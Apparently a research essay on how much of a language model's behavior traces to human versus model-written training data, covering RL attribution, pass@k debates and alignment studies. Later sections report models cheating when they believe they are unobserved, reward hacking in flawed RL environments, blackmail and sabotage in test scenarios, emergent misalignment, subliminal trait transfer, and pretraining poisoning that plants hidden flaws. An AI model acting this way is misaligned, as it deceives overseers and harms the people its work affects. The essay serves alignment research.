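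| Test | After fine-tuning | After preference tuning | After 750 RL steps | After 2,300 RL steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| PopQA (recall of facts) | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |

If we credit each stage with the change in score it produced when it ran, RL accounts for about half of the final score on IFBench, 9% on AIME, 1% on MMLU and −20% on PopQA, where it lowered the score. RL used 0.6% of the training tokens, so its token share is close to its influence on MMLU but far below its influence on IFBench.

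These figures don't give a human share, because the remaining credit belongs to a mixture of sources. The IFBench and AIME scores start only after fine-tuning, when the model had already learned from human web pages, synthetic midtraining data and millions of model-written answers. The table doesn't show how much each source contributed to those first scores.

One experiment does test combinations of stages. Ai2 took a fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters and applied preference tuning, 1,000 steps of RL, both, or neither. The average scores on ten tests were 72.7 with preference tuning, 71.9 with RL, 74.1 with both and 70.1 with neither. The Shapley value, which averages each stage's contribution over the two possible orders, assigns 2.4 points of the four-point gain to preference tuning and 1.6 to RL. On IFEval, another test of following instructions, it assigns a gain of 5.7 points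 to RL and a loss of 1.3 to preference tuning. But the model learned from model-written answers in both stages, so the experiment divides up only the model-written part of the training. The scores also come from a single run of each test.

The missing row can't be estimated from the others, because the same text can raise or lower a model's score depending on the training method. When Ai2 fine-tuned a development version of the 7-billion-parameter model on the better answers from its preference data, the average score fell from 70.3 to 64.5. When Ai2 instead paired those answers with worse ones in preference tuning, the score rose to 72.9. A token count would give the answers a positive weight in both cases.

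Ai2 also directly measured the effect of including reasoning traces and instruction data in midtraining. It trained a model on 100 billion tokens with these data and again with other material in their place. Including them raised the mathematics score from 43.1 to 48.7 and the score on multiple-choice science questions from 63.6 to 64.9. A similar experiment could compare all of the synthetic midtraining data with human text. For pretraining, which took more than 90% of Ai2's compute, such an experiment would require close to the compute needed to train the model again.

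The rewards used in RL would need their own entry, and they came from several sources. Programs checked whether the model had followed instructions, and a Qwen 3 model judged its chat responses. GPT-4.1 rewrote the problems and wrote the tests for many of the programming tasks.

Two missing pieces of information matter most for Olmo 3.1 Think. An estimate of how much of the web text came from models could change the human share by tokens more than all the other corrections combined. Scores on the same tests before and after every stage, starting with the pretrained model, would show when each ability appeared. Outside researchers could work on both because Ai2 has released the training data and intermediate checkpoints. For a model whose developer publishes only the finished weights, researchers would also need the number of rollout tokens and the amount of synthetic text in pretraining to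 fill in even the token row.

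## Whether reinforcement learning adds behavior or selects it from human text

RL can change a model's behavior greatly, but test scores before and after it don't show where the new behavior came from. The pretrained model may already have behaved that way occasionally, and RL only made it more common, or RL may have added a behavior that the pretrained model lacked. Researchers have disputed which explanation is right since 2025, mainly using mathematics and programming problems, because a program can check the answers.

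Whether RL adds behavior or selects it affects how to interpret the human share. If RL mostly selects among things the pretrained model could already do, nearly all of a model's abilities may come from pretraining even when half its compute went to rollouts. A compute count would then overstate how far the model has moved away from human text. If RL builds new behavior, a token count understates the change, since rollouts were only 0.6% of the training tokens even for Olmo 3.1 Think.

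A language model gives every possible text a nonzero probability, so with unlimited attempts it would produce any solution by chance. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, the study that started much of the dispute. The practical question is whether the pretrained model succeeds within a realistic number of attempts.

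### Success over many attempts

The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is:

**1 − (1 − p)^k**

Suppose a pretrained model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 1% of the time. Its pass@1 is 25.5%, and its pass@256 is 96%, because it has a 92% chance of solving even the harder problem at least once in 256 attempts. RL then raises the success rate on the easier problem to 90% and lowers the rate on the harder one to zero. Pass@1 rises to 45% because the model solves the easier problem more reliably, but pass@256 falls to 50% because it can no longer solve the harder one.

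Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They compared pretrained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that had gone through RL on mathematics problems. The RL versions did better with one attempt, but the pretrained models overtook them on every benchmark as the number of attempts rose to the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter pretrained model was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. Tests of programming and of reasoning about images gave similar results.

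A model can reach the right number by bad reasoning, so Yue and colleagues also read the solutions to the hardest grade-school problems each model solved, 25 per model. The pretrained model had produced at least one sound solution to 24 of its problems, and the RL version to 23. Lucky guesses therefore don't explain the pretrained model's success on these problems. Lucky guesses are even less likely in programming, because a solution has to pass every test.

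Yue and colleagues also measured how well the pretrained model could predict the text of the RL version's solutions, and found that they resembled the solutions the pretrained model was already most likely to write. This is weaker evidence than the pass@k results, since it comes from only two competition problems, with 16 solutions from each model.

By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its pretrained version, however many attempts each was given. The human share formula counts both rollouts and a teacher's solutions as model-written, but in these experiments only the teacher's solutions extended the range of problems the model could solve.

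These results are strong evidence of selection in the models that Yue and colleagues tested, but they leave the question open for larger models and longer training. Increasing the number of attempts per problem during RL from 8 to 32 improved pass@k slightly, but the pretrained model still scored higher at large k. Yue and colleagues didn't determine whether much more RL would reverse the result. They suggested that better exploration or tasks with many rounds of interaction might let a model learn something new.

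### How few weights RL changes

Another argument for selection is that RL leaves most of a model's weights almost unchanged. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after RL, a term they also apply to preference tuning. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights did not change. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had more than 8,000 steps of RL directly after pretraining, 86% stayed the same. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

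Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated two training runs from the same starting points, but let only the weights that had changed the first time change. Every weight in the new models ended up within 0.0001 of its value in the models from the first runs. The new models did at least as well on tests. On a set of mathematics problems, one scored 72.2 overall, compared with 69.8 for the original.

Reinforcement learning appears to change few weights mainly because the model trains on text close to what it would write anyway. Fine-tuning on a model's own successful answers also changed few weights, even though it uses the same next-token training as other fine-tuning. The size of the change therefore depends partly on who wrote the text, and a human-written solution in an unfamiliar style would probably alter more weights.

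A small share of a model's weights can still be a large number. DeepSeek-V3, the starting point for R1-Zero, has 671 billion weights, so changing 14% of them means changing about 94 billion. The RL changes that Mukherjee and colleagues studied were also spread across nearly all parts of the network and had more than 99% of the maximum possible rank, a measure of how many independent directions a change covers.

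The count of changed weights also depends on how the weights are stored and compared. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, to allow for the limited precision of the models' 16-bit numbers. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, cite evidence that limited precision is one reason so few weights change, and that the choice of optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, strongly affects how many do.

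Zhang and colleagues avoid part of this problem by choosing the weights before RL begins. For each weight, they calculate a quantity called the diagonal Fisher:

**F = average of (∂ log P(response) / ∂ weight)²**

P(response) is the probability that the model gives to one of its own responses, and the average runs over many prompts and responses. F is large if a small change in the weight would strongly affect what the model writes, and it doesn't depend on the reward. Zhang and colleagues prove that the average gradient for a weight can't exceed a measure of the training signal's strength multiplied by the square root of F, so weights with a very small F change slowly under any reward of ordinary strength.

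They tested this on a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, using RL on mathematics problems. Training only the 0.1% of weights with the highest F, about 1.7 million of them, gave 85% of the improvement from training all the weights, and training 5% gave 99%. Random selections of the same size did much worse. The pretrained model thus largely determines where in the weights RL can act. This fits the selection view, but it doesn't show whether the behavior learned there is new.

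*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) shrinks the update much further. Its method, TinyLoRA, trains a very small set of numbers that adjust the rest of the model. The updates often take up less than a kilobyte, about as much as a paragraph of plain text, yet the model often performs nearly as well as it would with full fine-tuning. This worked only for RL on large models. A kilobyte can't hold many new facts or methods, so most of what the model needed for these tasks must already have been in its weights.

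That result is better evidence for selection than the number of changed weights, because it limits how much the model could have learned from RL. It agrees with Ord's calculation that RL provides very little information per rollout. But it covers only certain tasks, and it shows how small an update can be, not what a long RL run does when it can change all the weights. A short instruction to check each step could also lead a model that already knew how to check a step to solve problems it had never solved before.

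### Choosing a persona

In 2026 Anthropic applied the idea of selection to a model's character. On this account, a model learns to imitate many characters, or personas, in pretraining, because predicting text requires predicting how different people would continue it. Post-training then selects one of these personas, the helpful assistant, and refines it. The assistant's character would therefore come largely from the pretraining text, even if models wrote all the post-training examples.

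The persona account is an interpretation of how models behave, and it has no single figure comparable to pass@k. It implies that training a model on one kind of behavior should affect other behaviors that belong to the same character. If RL instead builds habits separately for each task, its effects should stay closer to the tasks used in training. Pachocki is concerned that enough training toward hard objectives can bend a model's good-sounding thoughts. This suggests a third possibility, that a persona chosen from human text gradually stops controlling what the model does.

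Researchers can test such claims by measuring how often a trait appears at each point in RL. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a method for this called Trait Selection Decomposition, which quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It is meant to identify the pressures that encourage misaligned traits so that developers can remove them.

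RL can account for most of a trait's frequency even if the trait was present from the start. In the invented model discussed earlier, the cheating rate was 5% after training on human text alone and 50% after RL. At a rate of 5%, the model has a 95% chance of cheating at least once in 60 attempts, so it could already cheat before RL. But someone who gives the model a task once is ten times as likely to encounter cheating after RL. Pass@k with a large k helps show where a behavior came from, but the rate in single attempts is a better guide to how RL has changed what users experience.

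### Replies to the selection argument

One reply is that the RL runs were too short. Liu and colleagues argued in their ProRL research (2025) that prolonged RL expands what a model can solve and keeps it ahead of the pretrained model even over many attempts. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, cites this research as the main opposing view.

Longer RL training doesn't always expand the range of problems a model can solve. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for 20 passes through about 7,500 mathematics problems. Between the 5th and 20th passes, its average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. If prolonged RL does expand a model's range, the effect must depend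 on more than the number of steps.

Chen and colleagues argue that ordinary RL mostly trains on the wrong problems. Their model made eight attempts at each problem during training. If one attempt in eight succeeds, the chance of at least one success in 256 is almost exactly 100%, so more training on that problem can't noticeably raise pass@256. But it still makes the model favor its usual solutions, which can eliminate rare solutions to other problems. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) explains the losses similarly and predicts them on problems that the pretrained model rarely solves. With few attempts, the model can settle on a wrong approach before it happens to produce a correct one.

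Chen and colleagues followed the problems that the pretrained model had failed to solve in 256 attempts, and found that some became solvable during ordinary RL. The model became unable to solve a larger number of other problems, so its pass@256 still fell. The net loss in Yue and colleagues' results therefore doesn't rule out new abilities on individual problems.

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. Pass@256 then rose above the pretrained model's level on two difficult benchmarks. This is the study's most direct evidence that RL can extend a model's range without a teacher, but it is also compatible with selection. The model received no correct solutions in these updates. Training made its failed attempts less likely, which left more probability for everything else it might write. This looks more like a wider search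 of what the model could already write than the invention of a new method.

Chen and colleagues built a training method on this idea, giving most weight to problems that the model had not yet solved. On AIME 2025, a competition with 30 problems, it raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3%, or from 16 problems to 19. On three other benchmarks, pass@256 rose by at most 0.4 percentage points. Ordinary RL had lowered it on all four. The method prevented most of those losses, but the evidence that it lets the model solve a wider range of problems comes mainly from three problems.

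No finite number of failures can prove that a model was unable to solve a problem. A model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail 256 times in a row 77% of the time. Some of the problems that appeared to become solvable may therefore have been solvable all along, but with a very low chance of success. Chen and colleagues also note that they used only one training set and models with about 7 billion parameters.

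Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, report larger gains. They used five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. They first had each model attempt every training problem 256 times to find those at the edge of its ability. Next, they fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 of these problems, then applied RL to problems of suitable difficulty. After three rounds, average pass@256 was 9.8 percentage points higher than for the pretrained or instruction-tuned starting models. Ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points.

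The teacher's involvement makes it hard to use this result as evidence that RL itself adds anything. Yue and colleagues had already found that a teacher's solutions can extend the range of problems a model solves. Cai and colleagues used teacher solutions to only about 60 problems over the three rounds, but the model also improved on many problems outside that set. Their explanation is that the solutions make a few successes possible, which RL can then reinforce. If so, the new behavior comes from the teacher's solutions and RL together, and a token count would give the solutions almost no weight.

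*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* argues from theory that every gain in pass@1 comes with a loss in pass@k. It models RL as a single choice among complete responses, so making some more likely necessarily makes others less likely. With modified training, this loss doesn't have to appear on every benchmark. On MATH-500, Chen and colleagues' method raised pass@1 from 64.5% to 75.6% and pass@256 from 96.2% to 96.6%.

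*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) takes a position between selection and addition. A long solution succeeds only if every step does, so small improvements in each step can greatly raise the chance of success. Suppose a problem needs 50 steps, and a model gets each one right 70% of the time. It would need about 56 million attempts, on average, to solve the problem once. If RL raises the success rate for each step to 95%, the model solves the problem in about one attempt in 13. In practice it has gained a new ability, even though it has learned no new kind of step.

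This explanation accounts for much of the disagreement. RL can add little beyond reliability on short problems with a few familiar steps, but small improvements can accumulate over long tasks. Yue and colleagues tested mainly single questions, whereas developers now use RL for software tasks that require many actions. On such tasks, RL that only selects among steps the model could already produce can appear to add new behavior. Evidence that RL selects behavior in mathematics problems is therefore weak grounds for discounting its effect on a software agent.

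### Models trained from scratch

Most of these studies began with models that companies had already pretrained, often on data they had not fully disclosed. *EvoLM* (Qi, Nie and colleagues, 2025) instead trained more than 100 models of its own, most with 1 billion or 4 billion parameters. The researchers varied the amount of pretraining on general web pages, further pretraining on mathematical web pages, supervised fine-tuning and RL, so they could see how the effect of RL depends on the training before it.

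The gain from RL grew with the amount of mathematical text the model had already been trained on. Without that text, RL could leave a model worse than fine-tuning alone on several measures, including pass@16. Even without RL, adding 42 billion tokens of mathematical text and 8 billion of general text raised the score after fine-tuning from 6% to 21% on a set of grade-school mathematics problems. RL seems to have needed a suitable starting point, which in these models came mostly from further pretraining.

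As RL continued beyond four passes over its training problems, pass@16, the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts, fell sharply. On the problems the model could solve, the proportion of correct solutions kept rising. Qi and colleagues conclude that RL mainly made the model more confident in answers it could already produce. Earlier in training, though, RL had raised pass@16. One model with a billion parameters went from 34.5% after fine-tuning to 45.1% after RL. Sixteen attempts are too few to show that the model couldn't solve the additional problems before RL, since a model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all 16 attempts 72% of the time.

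EvoLM supports the view that RL selects behavior, but even proof that RL only selects what a pretrained model can already do would not show that the behavior came from human text. Yue, Chen, Zhang, Cai and their colleagues all relied mainly on Qwen models, and Tramel puts the synthetic text used for Qwen3 in the trillions of tokens. When RL brings out a way of reasoning in such a model, the model may have learned it from another model's worked solutions. The EvoLM models' pretraining data was closer to purely human text, but their fine-tuning data was largely written by models.

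A better test would measure pass@k before and after RL in a model whose developer had excluded model-written text as far as possible. Microsoft AI's MAI-Thinking-1 would be a good candidate, since it had seen no examples of model reasoning before RL. If its pretrained version could solve, within a few hundred attempts, the same problems it solves after RL, that would be much stronger evidence that RL was selecting from human text.

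### Capability at equal pretraining loss

Deployed models provide evidence at a much larger scale, though with less experimental control. In Kaplan's comparison, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but rising scores on Anthropic's capability index. According to 机器之心, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3, with a loss of 0.876 compared with 0.902, but was less capable after all its training, scoring 137 compared with 149.

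The relation between loss and capability score also varies among more recent Claude models. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, loss fell by only 0.002, while the score rose by 4.7 points. Between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, loss fell by 0.006, but the score rose by only 2 points. Some other part of training must account for much of the difference.

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 to RL. The timing of progress across the industry fits this explanation. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its own index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared and developers emphasized RL more. But other parts of AI development were changing at the same time, so we can't tell from the timing alone how much of the acceleration came from RL.

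Equal loss also doesn't mean that two pretrained models learned the same things. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, note that OpenAI measured loss on text from its own codebase. Two models could predict that code equally well but differ in their knowledge of medicine or history. Fine-tuning also comes between pretraining and the finished model, and may include solutions from a stronger model. A rise in capability at equal loss therefore can't be credited entirely to RL.

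Even if RL produced the whole improvement, the scores would not show whether it added behavior or selected it, because an index based on benchmark scores rises when a model becomes more reliable at tasks it could already do. In one of Yue and colleagues' comparisons, an RL model started nearly 30 points ahead of its pretrained version, then fell behind as the number of attempts per problem increased. The same could be true of o3. To find out, OpenAI would have to give the pretrained model hundreds of attempts at the problems o3 solves.

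These figures show that pretraining loss alone can't measure what RL contributes to a finished model, which is one of Kaplan's objections to using that loss to set limits on AI development. But they don't show how much weight to give RL in the human share.

### Misaligned behavior and the strength of pretraining

Kaplan also presents preliminary evidence that stronger pretraining makes a model easier to align. Four Claude models that went through post-training at about the same time received these scores for misaligned behavior in automated audits, according to 机器之心:

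| Model | Misaligned behavior (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The models appear in order of pretraining strength, weakest first. Kaplan's explanation is that a more capable pretrained model generalizes better from alignment training. This fits the persona account, since a model that understands people better may also form a more consistent idea of the character its developer wants. But four models are too few to separate the effect of pretraining from other differences, and the whole range is only about half a point.

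The model with the lowest misalignment score was also the most aware that it was being tested. Anthropic's analysis of audits found that this awareness affected a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, and in 36% for Opus 5.5 (cheema, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, 2026). The lower misalignment score could therefore partly reflect better recognition of tests.

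An experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) shows how large this effect can be. In a task designed to tempt models to cheat, Fable 5.2 took a prohibited shortcut in 34% of attempts. When the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, the rate fell to 7%. The same line reduced Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from one task and a few days of work, and peralice calls it very tentative, but it is a good reason not to accept the audit scores uncritically.

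Awareness of a test doesn't always improve behavior. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations during real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did, and a false description had the opposite effect to a true one. The bias in Anthropic's audits could therefore go in either direction, although peralice's result makes it more likely that Fable 5.2's score is too favorable.

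Kaplan is more concerned about developers relying on heavy RL instead of stronger pretraining. Anthropic uses thousands of RL environments, which are simulated tasks that a model attempts and is scored on. If an environment's scoring is flawed, intensive training can make the model more likely to pursue the score instead of the task's real purpose. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post, says there is evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents.

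RL can make cheating more common by reinforcing tricks the pretrained model already tries. Olmo 3.1 Think made 1,024 attempts for each RL update. If a pretrained model tries a trick in 1% of its attempts, it will appear about ten times in an update of that size. If a faulty test accepts the trick and rejects most honest attempts, the update makes the trick more common, and the next batch will probably contain more examples to reinforce.

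## Whether a small share of the data can decide behavior

Small datasets can also change a model's behavior without reinforcement learning. *LIMA* (2023) is the usual source for the idea that about a thousand well-chosen examples can turn a pretrained model into a useful assistant. Researchers have since used small datasets to give models specific faults. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes models of 7 to 20 billion parameters that learned sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, from about 20 examples repeated ten times. The researchers used about 1,000 examples, repeated five times, to produce models that exploit flaws in how their work is scored.

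A thousand examples of 1,000 tokens each total a million tokens, or 0.00001% of a 10-trillion-token training run. If sets this small decide how a model acts, the human share of tokens is a poor guide to whose text shaped its behavior. Experiments support this for some behaviors, but many of the effects are narrow or easy to reverse.

### Bad advice with broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on code with security flaws. The models then gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, a result known as emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists 41 datasets reported to cause it, including some on medical, legal and financial advice.

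In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) measured how much data the effect requires. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, then asked it 44 questions, ten times each, about personal relationships, safety and its view of the world. Another model graded about 45% of the answers as misaligned. Such answers were very rare before the fine-tuning. If the examples average 500 tokens, the set has about 3 million, roughly a millionth of a training run of several trillion tokens.

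Most of the 5,900 examples were not needed to produce the misalignment. A random 5% of them, or 295 examples, produced a slightly higher rate of misalignment than the full set. With 1%, or 59 examples, the effect was small. But when Paulo and colleagues repeated the 59 most influential examples until the number of gradient updates matched the full run, most of the effect returned. The 59 least influential examples, repeated just as often, barely changed the model.

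The choice of examples mattered more than their number. The model's rate of misaligned answers ranged from about 20% to 60% depending on which 5% of the examples it trained on, even though every example contained bad advice. Removing the most influential fifth of the full set lowered the rate from 45% to 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. A token count wouldn't capture these differences. A fixed list of important examples wouldn't correct the count either, because the most influential examples differed from model to model.

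Emergent misalignment depends on what the fine-tuning data contains, not just on the additional training. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, reports that GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on synthetic bad advice in several subjects, but not after training on good advice in the same subjects. When OpenAI used human-written data instead, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. The clearest cases of a tiny dataset changing a model's character therefore come from model-written text, perhaps because a model can generate thousands of examples that share the same fault and little else.

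Small datasets don't produce the effect reliably. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* uses only datasets with at least 4,000 examples, so that a weak result is less likely to come from a shortage of data. Misalignment also varies with the question. In Paulo and colleagues' tests, it was more common in answers to questions about safety and harm, which often ask for advice and so resemble the training data, than in answers to questions about the model's view of the world.

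### Preferences hidden in lists of numbers

A dataset can also pass on a trait that no reader would find in it. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues gave a model a preference for an animal and had it generate lists of numbers. They removed any reference to the animal, then fine-tuned a second model on the lists. The second model acquired the same preference, an effect known as subliminal learning.

A student model can pick up a teacher model's new preference from numbers the teacher writes, because the preference slightly shifts many of the teacher's weights and so changes the probabilities of everything it writes. If the student starts from the same weights, learning to reproduce those numbers shifts its weights in roughly the same direction. If it starts from different weights, the same training may have a different effect. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) concludes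 that a shared starting point is required.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that subliminal learning can occur without a shared starting point between teacher and student, though the effect is then usually slight. They trained students on up to 10,000 filtered lists of numbers, mostly using small Pythia models with 160 million parameters, and compared them with control students trained on an unbiased teacher's numbers. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students favored the animal more than any control did. Among those students, the animal's probability rose by a median of 35.3 percentage points. When the two models differed in both their starting weights and the order of their pretraining data, 19% of students exceeded every control, with a median rise of only 0.8 points.

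Tang and colleagues also tested what carries the preference by replacing the teacher's lists with random ones in which each number appeared just as often but in no meaningful order. In Pythia models, these lists kept 40% to 92% of the effect, so a large part of the signal was how often each number occurred. In OLMo models with a billion parameters, they kept only 5% to 36%. However, earlier work on larger models, summarized in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), found that the transfer depends mostly on a few positions where teachers with different preferences would predict different tokens. Leaving those tokens out of training mostly removes the transfer.

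In a second method, the student writes the text and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. A few hundred distinct texts, each reused many times, gave about 90% of the transfer that 20,000 texts did. The author rule for h can miss this kind of influence. A developer can use the same method on human-written pages. Every token would then have a human author and h would be 1, but the student would be learning the teacher's probabilities as well as the author's words. A token count wouldn't show the teacher's influence, though Tang and colleagues didn't test this case.

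Most of this evidence concerns preferences for animals, which are easy to measure and unimportant in themselves. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models also tended to follow long training that damaged the student model's general language ability. The result matters most for developers who train a model on the output of a closely related model, such as an earlier version.

In *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026) show how much a developer could hide on purpose. They used RL to train a model to paraphrase Wikipedia articles, rewarding each paraphrase for its estimated effect on a second model, GPT-2, that would train on it. After GPT-2 trained on the paraphrases, a 21-by-21 patch of its weights formed a working QR code. The QR code had no reported effect on what GPT-2 wrote, but ordinary model-written paraphrases of the same articles,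 at the same length, would not have produced it.

### Planted documents and stories about AI

The studies so far added data after pretraining, but a small amount of text can also affect a model when it is mixed into the pretraining corpus, which can contain trillions of tokens. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that a roughly fixed number of planted documents could install a hidden flaw in models of different sizes, even though the larger models trained on more text. If the same documents work in a corpus of 100 billion tokens and in one of a trillion, the share needed is ten times smaller in the larger corpus, so no percentage of the corpus could serve as a safe limit.

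Researchers don't yet know whether a fixed number of documents can also set a model's broader character. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested a fixed percentage instead. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens of mostly web text, and gave some of them an extra 5.5 billion synthetic tokens, about 1% of the total. The added documents included news articles, research papers and science fiction, all describing AI systems in high-stakes situations. The systems behaved well in one version of the documents and badly in another.

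The test posed dilemmas with two possible actions and recorded how often the model, acting as an AI assistant, chose the misaligned one. The results before post-training were:

| Pretraining data | Dilemmas covered by the synthetic documents | Other dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text without most discussion of AI | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus 1% about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
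| Ordinary text plus 1% about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding 1% synthetic text about well-behaved AI had a larger effect than removing the 9.3% of pretraining text that a filter flagged, mainly for discussing AI. The second column of results is better evidence than the first. Tice and colleagues generated thousands of documents for each dilemma in the first column, so the training data closely matched that part of the test. They generated none for the dilemmas in the second column, and the models improved about as much on those.

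The documents about badly behaved AI made up the same 1% share of training and came from the same process, but they raised misalignment by only six points on the familiar dilemmas and not at all on the others. After fine-tuning and preference tuning, the model trained on them was less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text. A 1% share can therefore have a large effect, a small one, or one that later reverses.

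The benefit of the positive documents lasted through post-training. When a prompt told the finished models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with documents about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. But post-training in this study included no reinforcement learning on hard tasks, and the two-choice questions don't measure what a model would do over a long piece of work. Average scores on seven capability tests were also two to four percentage points lower with the added documents.

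### Advice, reasons and wording

Anthropic has tried similar methods on its own models. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. They tested whether the models would blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime when a fictional scenario gave them a motive. Claude Sonnet 4 did one of these things in 22% of attempts. Fine-tuning on different sets of model-written text changed that rate as follows:

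| Additional training data | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, with the model behaving well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with the model also explaining its values | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of these | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice dataset matched the effect of a dataset 28 times its size, even though it resembles the test much less. In the advice conversations, a person faces the dilemma and the model only discusses it, while in the test the model has to act. In a 10-trillion-token run, 3 million tokens would be 0.00003% of the total.

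The content of those 3 million tokens was decisive. In the last step of making the dataset, a model rewrote each answer to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, the rate of misaligned actions was 19%, almost as high as with no extra training. In a token count, h would be zero for both the original and the rewritten answers. The constitution would not count at all, because it guided the rewriting but was not part of the dataset.

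Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on synthetic documents that resemble pretraining text. A large set of documents about the constitution, combined with fictional stories about admirable AI characters, cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. In a smaller model, the improvement from the constitution documents lasted through a later stage of RL. That RL rewarded harmless behavior, though, so it didn't test whether good character survives heavy training toward other goals. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods might not stop a model from learning to cheat in RL tasks that reward cheating.

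In the smallest of these experiments, Brazilek and Dunn varied only the style of writing. They fine-tuned models on 100 passages about animals, each about 140 characters long, which comes to about 3,500 tokens in total at four characters per token. They measured how strongly each model preferred answers that favored animal welfare over alternatives that used nearly the same vocabulary. The score is the difference in average log-probability per token, so zero means no preference.

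In Llama 3.2 1B, passages that stated claims with certainty left the score 0.19 higher than passages that presented similar claims as preliminary. Moral words such as "cruel" raised it by 0.17 compared with neutral descriptions. Hedged language and concrete sensory detail lowered it, and writing in the first person made no measurable difference.

These are small changes to an opinion the model already had. Before any fine-tuning, Llama preferred the answer favoring animal welfare on 48 of the 50 questions, with a score of 0.77. Both sets of passages about certainty lowered the score, to 0.69 with the assertive wording and 0.50 with the other. In a model with 7 billion parameters, that gap of 0.19 shrank to 0.01 and was no longer statistically significant. Brazilek and Dunn suggest that 100 passages is close to the minimum that can shift a model of that size.

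### How far the effects reach

Training on a small dataset often changes only what a model does in similar situations. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often affect its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey has direct experience of these failures as a member of Anthropic's interpretability team, which increasingly investigates why Claude has misbehaved.

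Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, on scenarios like those in the blackmail test, and its rate of blackmail fell almost to zero. But according to Kutasov and colleagues, it misbehaved in situations unlike its training far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic did not train on scenarios like the test's. A developer who looked only at the blackmail test would have concluded that a small dataset had fixed the model's character. The advice dataset did better on a separate, broader audit, which is the main reason to think its effect was more general.

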